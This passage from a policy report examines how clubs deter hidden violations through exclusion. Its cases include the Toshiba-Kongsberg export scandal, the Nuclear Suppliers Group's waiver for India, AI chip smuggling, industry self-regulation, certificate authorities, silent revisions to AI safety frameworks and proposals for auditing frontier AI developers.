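| March 1988 | Tokyo District Court | Fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended prison sentences |
| December 1988 | United States | Barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg and the two subsidiaries, and banned the subsidiaries' products, for three years |

The first machines had been running in Leningrad for five years when the American sanctions began. The Tokyo court could not punish anyone for selling the machines, because a three-year time limit had expired before the arrests. It instead convicted the company for supplying parts and software after the sale. If a time limit starts at the violation rather than its discovery, a violator can escape punishment by hiding the violation until the limit expires.

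Japan's one-year ban cost Toshiba Machine much more than the fine. King's College London estimates that the company lost more than $100 million in exports, compared with $28 million of revenue from the eight machines. If revenue is a fair guide to both the gain and the loss, the formula for a violator that keeps its gain gives a threshold of 28%. Any higher chance of discovery should have deterred Toshiba Machine, provided that it expected the ban.

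The company probably didn't expect to be caught or punished so harshly. The ban was the most severe administrative penalty the ministry could impose, and both Japan and Norway considered their legal penalties too weak for the offence, according to a 1987 US government document released by the CIA. Escaping notice also looked likely. Norwegian police later established that a Kongsberg subsidiary had supplied the Soviet Union with 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Most had gone first to firms in other European countries, which fitted them to their own equipment and re-exported it.

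Governments also disagreed about whom to punish. A lawyer Toshiba had hired to investigate told The Christian Science Monitor that the "highest level" of Toshiba Machine had approved the sales. The parent company said it had known nothing about them. It made about a tenth of its sales in the United States, and some members of Congress wanted to ban its products there. The Reagan administration and Toshiba's lobbyists opposed sanctions, and the final import ban covered only the two subsidiaries.

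In August 1987 the CIA briefed officials on strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company had separately passed microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied this too. A Pentagon official complained that the agency should report only what it could prove in court. *The Toshiba Case* predicts that the problem will recur, because intelligence agencies often have good evidence against a violator that would not be enough for a conviction. An AI club would have to decide in advance whether such evidence justified exclusion or only an inspection.

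The Soviet Union kept the machines, but the damage from the sale remains uncertain. King's College London cites estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

The affair led to stricter controls. Japan planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80 and lengthened its time limit to five years, while Norway proposed extending its own from two years to ten. In a September 1987 statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the White House argued that weak national controls were the main problem and that allied governments had to fix them, but Congress also wanted to penalize companies. The US Code (GovInfo) directs the president, with some exceptions, to sanction foreign violators of such controls for two to five years, which gives a company considering a similar sale a much clearer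 idea of what it could lose.

### The waiver for India

Toshiba and Kongsberg secretly broke an export-control club's rules. In 2008 another such club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, openly waived one of its rules for India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. India, which has never signed the treaty, is not one of them. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that countries without that status must open all their nuclear sites to inspection before they could buy most nuclear goods. India would not open its military sites, so the rule shut it out of the market.

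President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed in 2005 to resume civilian nuclear trade, but they needed the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, six governments raised concerns at a meeting in August 2008, and almost half the members proposed a total of about 50 amendments. Several governments wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested another bomb.

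The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes how the opposition gave way at a three-day meeting in September. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned foreign officials, and India's foreign minister repeated his country's pledge not to test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand apparently held out longest. China also had doubts, but Bush spoke to President Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away on the last day (Pacific Forum, 2019). The members then approved the waiver with slight changes, though one diplomat said afterwards that "a lot of us felt pressured".

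NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) says that in return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, accept inspections of the civilian sites and adopt the group's export rules. India also promised not to pass on technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Rice called the waiver a "very big step forward" for non-proliferation, and it brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection. But India kept its weapons and could keep making material for more.

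Other governments might conclude that exclusion will end if they wait long enough, which would weaken the threat, although perhaps not by much. In the earlier example, a company loses 50 if it is excluded permanently. It would lose almost 41 if it were excluded for 16 years, the time between the 1992 rule and the waiver. Few governments or companies would consider a violation worthwhile just because the penalty might end in 16 years. The threat would weaken more if they expected to be readmitted sooner because of their size or their usefulness to an important member.

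The group also made it harder to exclude India again. The waiver lets any member call a meeting if it has concerns, but it does not end trade automatically. Since the group decides by consensus, one member could block a cut-off. New Zealand declared that a nuclear test would void the waiver, and American law requires the United States to stop trading after a test unless the president intervenes. Arms Control Wonk (2008) observed that Indian officials believed the agreement would soften the consequences of a test, while other governments believed they could isolate India again. A penalty is a weak deterrent if the target expects the club's members to disagree about imposing it.

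India is still not a member. Some governments think admitting it would strengthen the rules, while others object because it has nuclear weapons and has not signed the treaty. World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* reports that the group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, and that Indian critics saw this as a retreat from the waiver.

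Existing members have stretched the rules too. Between the late 1990s and 2007 Russia supplied India with nuclear fuel and equipment, claiming exceptions for reactor safety and for contracts signed before 1992. China used the exception for old contracts to justify selling reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the documents the two countries cited were not supply contracts, and that Russia had not shown that safety was at risk. Reitmann describes no penalty for either country.

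### The Khan network

A country that a club refuses to supply may also buy from a seller outside it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s and took home designs for uranium centrifuges. With these designs he built up Pakistan's enrichment programme, using many parts from European companies. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

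Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, and traders in Dubai handled the shipments. The Malaysian company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The network also used engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa, which were all members by 2000, so membership did not guarantee that a government knew what its companies were doing.

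American and British intelligence agencies eventually learned a good deal about the network, partly from informants. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where searchers found centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him almost immediately. The club could not have deterred Khan, because he did not need its members' permission to trade.

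Khan's success would be hard to repeat with advanced AI chips. A good machine shop can make many centrifuge parts from a drawing, but chip production is much more concentrated. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the industrial goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. For now, smugglers of advanced chips mostly have to divert products made within the club.

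### Proposals for a chip club

The main producers of the most advanced AI chips are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield suggests using this concentration to enforce safety rules. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop exporting large quantities of these chips to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety standards. A country could regain access by meeting the standards. Because there are few main producers, the agreement could start with a small group.

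It would grow out of the American export controls of October 2022, which aim mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Belfield proposes four stages:

1. Members give every advanced chip a unique identity and record each sale in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for its chips until it records a transfer, and auditors check samples at random.
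3. Manufacturers build in security features, which could include a way to verify a chip's location or disable it remotely.
4. Members make access to chips depend on compliance with the safety standards.

Random audits could be quite effective against large diversions. If smugglers had taken 5,000 chips out of a registered million, auditors who checked 600 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The registry would also solve the problem of attribution by showing who was responsible for the missing chip. But the audit would fail if the owner could pass off a fake or borrowed chip as the missing one.

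Audits of this kind can catch a buyer that resells chips, but not a company that keeps its chips and uses them for a forbidden training method. The AI agency would have to detect that separately. If it did, Belfield proposes that the national government restrict the company's chip purchases, and that the club restrict the whole country's purchases if the government fails to act. Punishing the company directly would spare compliant companies in the same country, which a country-wide exclusion would also harm.

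How much a violator would lose depends on how soon it needs new chips. Belfield argues that stockpiling is difficult because each generation of chips quickly becomes outdated. If a company normally doubles its computing power every year, then three months after exclusion it would have 84% of what it would otherwise have had. After a year it would have half, and after two years a quarter. Exclusion would therefore be a serious threat to a company planning several more years of development, but a weak one to a company that had nearly finished its forbidden project.

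A club could make the penalty faster by controlling chips after delivery. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include "offline licensing" among their proposals for a system that could halt dangerous training. A chip with this feature needs a new licence periodically to keep running at full speed, so the club could let a violator's licences expire. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. Offline licensing would also not affect the millions of chips already sold without it, and some governments might refuse to buy chips that foreigners could switch off.

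Belfield anticipates other objections. Countries without the right to buy chips might resent the agreement as an unfair division of the world, as many resent the nuclear treaty. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import many chips and might object to new conditions. The restrictions would also encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and new chip industries outside the club.

No such agreement existed at the end of 2025, but the United States had begun to organise its suppliers. That December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. Signatories promise to cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology. The declaration is a political statement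 and does not make a member's access to chips depend on how its laboratories train or test their models.

### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders can see of the smuggling. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that chip smuggling was small and insignificant, as assessments that Belfield could cite in September 2024 had concluded.

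*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that the US Department of Justice had broken up by December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. By Parshall's figures, 5,000 chips could complete a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in two years, which is 25 times the threshold at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

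In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said the case involved about $390 million. As with Toshiba's machines, the paperwork looked acceptable until someone had a reason to check it, which here was an anonymous tip.

Smuggling was still an issue in December 2026. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told senators he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He said the company had complied with export controls, and Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official knew of no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia. A supplier can follow the rules and still lose track of its products after several resales, which a registry would be meant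 to prevent.

### Copying models and controlling their export

A company that cannot get enough chips can save computing power through distillation, which means putting many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

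Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same article, an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

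This violates the American companies' terms, and it is easy to hide because a single question asked for distillation looks like any other and a developer can spread its questions over many accounts. The companies can look for suspicious patterns and close the accounts, but this is a mild penalty for a Chinese developer. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, so a developer there that obeys the rules gets no access either.

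On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

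The controls would give China a way to exclude others, but the exemption limits what a Western club could achieve. A developer that lost access to American models could still download Chinese models that are already public, which no government can withdraw.

### Whether a party already denied chips has anything left to lose

Denying a target access to chips encourages it to find or build another source. Gomes points to R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 despite severe limits on the hardware it could buy. R1 rivalled leading American models at much lower cost. Gomes concludes that export controls alone cannot prevent the development of very capable models, and argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smugglers and unregulated suppliers.

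R1 is weaker evidence that the controls were useless. DeepSeek might have built something better with more chips, and it trained on Nvidia hardware rather than Chinese chips. China had also been trying to develop its own chip industry since long before 2022. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy Huawei's AI chips, since Nvidia's best ones are hard to get, but it is difficult to say how much this has sped up the industry's growth.

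India's nuclear programme is a longer-running example. After Canada withdrew its help in the 1970s, Indian engineers continued to build reactors based on the Canadian design. By 2008 the country had a working industry, but a shortage of uranium kept many of its reactors well below full power. More than three decades of denial had made India less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it still had reasons to want them back, so the waiver was worth making concessions for.

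Such remaining needs matter under the deterrence formula. If a country cannot buy advanced chips however it behaves, threatening to withhold them adds nothing to its loss, L, so the threat would not deter a violation even if detection were certain. CoCom, for example, had little left to withhold from the Soviet Union, though it could threaten the companies that supplied the machines.

Belfield's agreement would address this by offering restricted countries a way to earn access. If a Chinese developer could buy the latest chips only as long as inspectors found no violations, it would risk losing them by breaking the rules. The United States has already loosened its controls for another reason. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Buyers get access under those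 terms by paying, so a hidden safety violation would not put their supply at risk.

Offering chips in exchange for inspections has its own danger, because the chips make the recipient more capable even if it later cheats. Members could reduce this risk by selling in small batches and inspecting between deliveries. They would also have to make the offer while foreign chips are clearly better than Chinese ones, since a buyer with a good domestic supplier would lose little by refusing.

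## Standards bodies, certificates and voluntary codes

Governments can withhold chips or close a market, but a club of companies usually has less to take away. An industry association or standards body mainly offers its members a good reputation, through a logo, a certificate or a place on a list. The other members lose little by withholding these, so the threat should be believable. But a good reputation also attracts companies that don't deserve it, and the club may have reasons not to punish them.

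### Why poor performers join

In *Green Clubs* (2010), van 't Veld and Kotchen treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs because members share a reputation that non-members can be excluded from. Suppose customers pay a certified company an extra 10 a year as long as they believe that all certified companies follow the rules, and following them costs 6. An honest member gains 4, but a member that secretly ignores the rules gains 10, so it has a stronger reason to join.

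If customers come to think that only half the members comply, they might pay only half the premium. The certificate would then bring in 5, less than the cost of complying. Honest members would do better to leave or stop following the rules, while a cheat would still gain 5 from the certificate.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, distinguish two problems with self-regulation, which are adverse selection, where poor performers join to disguise their record, and moral hazard, where members make less effort after joining. They add that membership works as a kind of insurance, because a company that has an accident can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. This is most useful to companies that expect accidents.

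Expulsion can solve the second problem if the club detects enough of the cheating. In the example, if expulsion is permanent and each year's income is worth 90% as much as the previous year's, a member does better to comply when the club catches at least 17% of cheats each year. But the threat of expulsion does not deter a company from joining if compliance would cost it 12. Although it could never profit from honest membership, it can join, cheat and collect 10 a year until the club catches it, and end up no worse off than if it had never joined. The club therefore also has to screen applicants or charge an entry fee that cheats forfeit.

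Members of a self-regulating body may also prefer not to know about each other's violations. When outsiders cannot tell one company from another, a scandal at one harms them all, so members have a reason to press each other to behave but also to keep quiet about any violation they discover. Nunez (2007), in *Can self regulation work?*, models a self-regulating body that can detect and expose fraud by its members. The body deters fraud only if exposing a cheat improves its own reputation, but in that case the cheat can successfully bribe it to stay silent. Nunez still finds less fraud with a bribed body than with no self-regulation. Van Koten, in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, describes the record of real self-regulating bodies as mixed and notes that in theoretical models such bodies have incentives to set lax standards or cover up what they find.

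### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In American polls, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

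The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report, which its chief executive signed but nobody outside the company had to check. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors can jointly punish another company.

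King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical's emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and industry.

Members in 1990 tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business and to work in dirtier parts of the industry. This fits the theory of adverse selection but is not strong evidence for it, because companies already in the association had to adopt the programme when it began. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards or that clean ones left.

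Members also reduced their emissions, measured relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That method estimates the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study therefore gives little reason to think the programme reduced pollution, but it does not establish that the programme made pollution worse.

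Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. For instance, political pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey may make the company more likely to join but should not directly affect emissions at its plant in Louisiana. Using such differences and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline.

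The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no reduction from membership. Only some of its calculations showed an increase in pollution intensity, of 7% to 9%. The method also assumes that a company's plants do not share cleaner technology with one another. But none of these studies found that members cleaned up faster on average, even though members had promised to.

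From 2005 the association required its members to obtain certification from outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, likewise found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so they could confirm that a company had a procedure for setting pollution targets even if the targets were lax.

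The American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had more success. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer members, and they competed less. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King identifies impartial checking and outside pressure from government or campaigners as features of programmes that work.

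### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and more than 300,000 organisations held certificates by 2014. To get one, a company must write an environmental policy, set objectives, train staff and review its progress. An outside auditor then checks the system and returns regularly. The certifying body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, a power of expulsion that Responsible Care was reluctant to use. But the standard sets no limit on emissions, so a heavy polluter can qualify if it manages its pollution in the prescribed way.

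Findings on the effects of ISO 14001 are mixed. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) reports that wider adoption is associated with lower energy intensity, lower greenhouse gas emissions and more use of renewable energy. In a study of 1,961 factories, Ferron Vilchez (2016) found that those with more symbolic environmental efforts were more likely to adopt the standard. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, cites several earlier papers in which certified companies did not always improve.

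These results are compatible if some companies use the standard to change how they work and others mainly want the certificate. Customers cannot easily tell which kind a company is, since both kinds hold the same certificate. The auditor might be able to tell them, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much that arrangement matters. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an approved auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them, even though an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. Some plants could buy a report for $200 to $300, generally less than the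 cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
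- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20%.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

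Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. All fit the deterrence formula. With random assignment, auditors no longer gained repeat business by lying. Repeat measurements made lies more likely to be discovered, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator withdrew their licences. That threat had existed for years but had little force while nobody checked the readings.

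Repeat checks work well on smokestacks because an engineer can return within a couple of weeks and measure roughly the same emissions. A repeat check could catch an AI auditor who overlooked a forbidden training method only if the developer had kept complete records of the training run.

### How browsers punish certificate authorities

The most effective exclusion by a private group is the one web browser makers impose on certificate authorities, the companies that sign websites' digital certificates. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser uses the certificate to confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The authority is supposed to check who controls the web address before signing. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. An authority removed from the main lists has almost nothing left to sell, because visitors to its customers' websites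 see a security warning.

In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on Iranians. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not make it public. The break-in became known at the end of August, after an Iranian user asked about a warning in Google's Chrome browser. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

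Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. The logs use cryptography to reveal whether anyone has deleted or altered an entry. Website owners can monitor the logs for certificates they never requested. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without proof of logging, so a certificate that an authority keeps secret won't work in the most popular browser.

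In September 2015 Google found a google.com certificate in the logs that it had not requested. Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had created it during internal testing. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then admitted to thousands, most of them for unregistered web addresses. After an outside researcher found more bad certificates in 2017, Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates, a number Symantec disputed. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in stages, ending in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor.

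WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, lost browser makers' trust faster. In 2016 an investigation by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated security method. WoSign had also bought another authority, StartCom, without telling Mozilla, and had once issued a certificate for GitHub's main web address to somebody who controlled only a subdomain. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both companies about two months after it opened discussion of the case, and Apple and Google took similar action. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

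Several conditions made this possible. Each certificate carries the signature of the authority that issued it, so it is clear who is responsible. The authority cannot earn money from a certificate without showing it to browsers, so the product itself contains the evidence of a violation. The few browser makers that judge violations do not depend on the authorities for income, and their users would blame them for a security failure. They could also limit the damage to innocent websites by giving them time to buy certificates elsewhere. Even so, Chrome continued to trust some Symantec certificates for three years after the first discovery. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015, and a sudden ban would have broken a large part of the web.

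AI developers can sell a model without showing anyone how they trained it. A club could copy part of the system used for website certificates by requiring developers to enter a digital fingerprint of each test result and training record in a public log as they work. A developer could not then change a record without leaving evidence, but it could still leave a failed test out of the log. Browsers prevent such omissions by rejecting certificates that aren't logged, whereas a customer using a finished model can't tell that a test is missing.

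### What AI codes and certificates offer

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, probably offers developers the most valuable benefit of any current AI code. The AI Act places legal duties on developers whose models pose systemic risks, and signing the code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. A developer that does not sign, such as Meta, has the same duties but must show compliance by other means. Signing saves a company legal work but does not give it access to a market that is closed to non-signers.

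A signatory that broke the code could lose this advantage, but the serious penalties come from the Act. From August 2026, it allows the European Commission to fine such developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Both powers apply even to developers that never signed the code.

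The Frontier Model Forum is closer to a traditional industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members write guidance on good practice and share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The forum could stop sharing information with a violator, but this could undermine safety, because the violator might then miss a warning about a dangerous flaw. The members are also competitors, so expelling one could raise the same antitrust questions that arose in the chemical industry. No member is publicly known to have lost its membership over a safety violation.

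A developer can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 AI management standard that works much like ISO 14001. Business customers may ask for the certificate, so a company could lose sales if the certifying body withdrew it. The auditor checks whether the company has a system for managing AI risks and follows it, but the standard does not set a level of danger at which development must stop. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The training errors that Redwood criticised would not necessarily put such a certificate at risk, because the standard does not specify which parts of a model's output a developer may use in training.

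More specific promises appear in the companies' own safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so it is hard for an outsider to show that the company broke its word. California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a company can reduce its exposure to these fines by promising less, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

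### Silent changes to safety frameworks

AI developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often they do so without saying so. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and marked a change as material if it affected, for example, what a promise covered, how binding it was or what would trigger it.

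For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change. The table shows the results for five of the revisions and for all eight that came with an account and were fully traced against it.

| Revision | Material changes | Clearly announced | Mentioned only in general terms | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
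| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| All eight revisions | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Zhu calls 30% of the changes silent under a lenient standard, which counts only those that the developer did not mention, and 64% under a strict standard, which also counts those mentioned only in general terms. xAI made the four remaining revisions and published no account of them.

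Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the strict standard, developers made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind deleted the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

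A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 items. Other Claude models, but no other person, then repeated the coding as a check. On a sample of 50 items, two of these models matched Zhu's judgments about disclosure only moderately well, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. During the checks, Zhu also moved 84 changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which affects the lenient figure but not the strict one. The precise percentages are therefore uncertain. The finding that developers leave many changes unexplained is more reliable, because the other coders' strict rates on the sample were only a few points lower than Zhu's. It would still be worth having people repeat the coding, particularly since Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies studied.

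A developer that expects to break a promise can delete it from its framework first, leaving no violation to detect. The deletion is not strictly a hidden violation, because the new text is public. A club that relied on members' own frameworks would need to hold each member to a dated version and require notice before any change.

California requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its safety framework within 30 days, and the EU code asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both with a general description, and proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide much of this information. Anthropic has published one for five of the seven revisions to its framework, but not for the largest, from version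 2.2 to 3.0.

### Proposals to audit frontier developers

Even when a developer's framework is stable and specific, someone has to check whether the developer follows it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the leading developers as whole organisations, including models that they use only internally. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as training processes, records of computing use and notes of safety decisions. This access might reveal a skipped test or a forbidden training method.

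The proposal grades audits by how much they take on trust:

- At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them.
- Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, involves more confidential access and a broader look at the organisation.
- Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

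Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So for now, an audit could catch carelessness and some dishonesty, but a clean report would not prove that a determined company had hidden nothing.

Practice at the end of 2025 was well short of level 2. Most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. Developers took part voluntarily and could influence what evaluators examined and published. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first level 1 audits was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

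They also take the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system seriously, pointing to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed or overlooked enormous frauds. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting their new job. They recommend finding alternatives to having developers pay their auditors, but do not settle on one. The Gujarat experiment supports going further, by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. Some contributors work for organisations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

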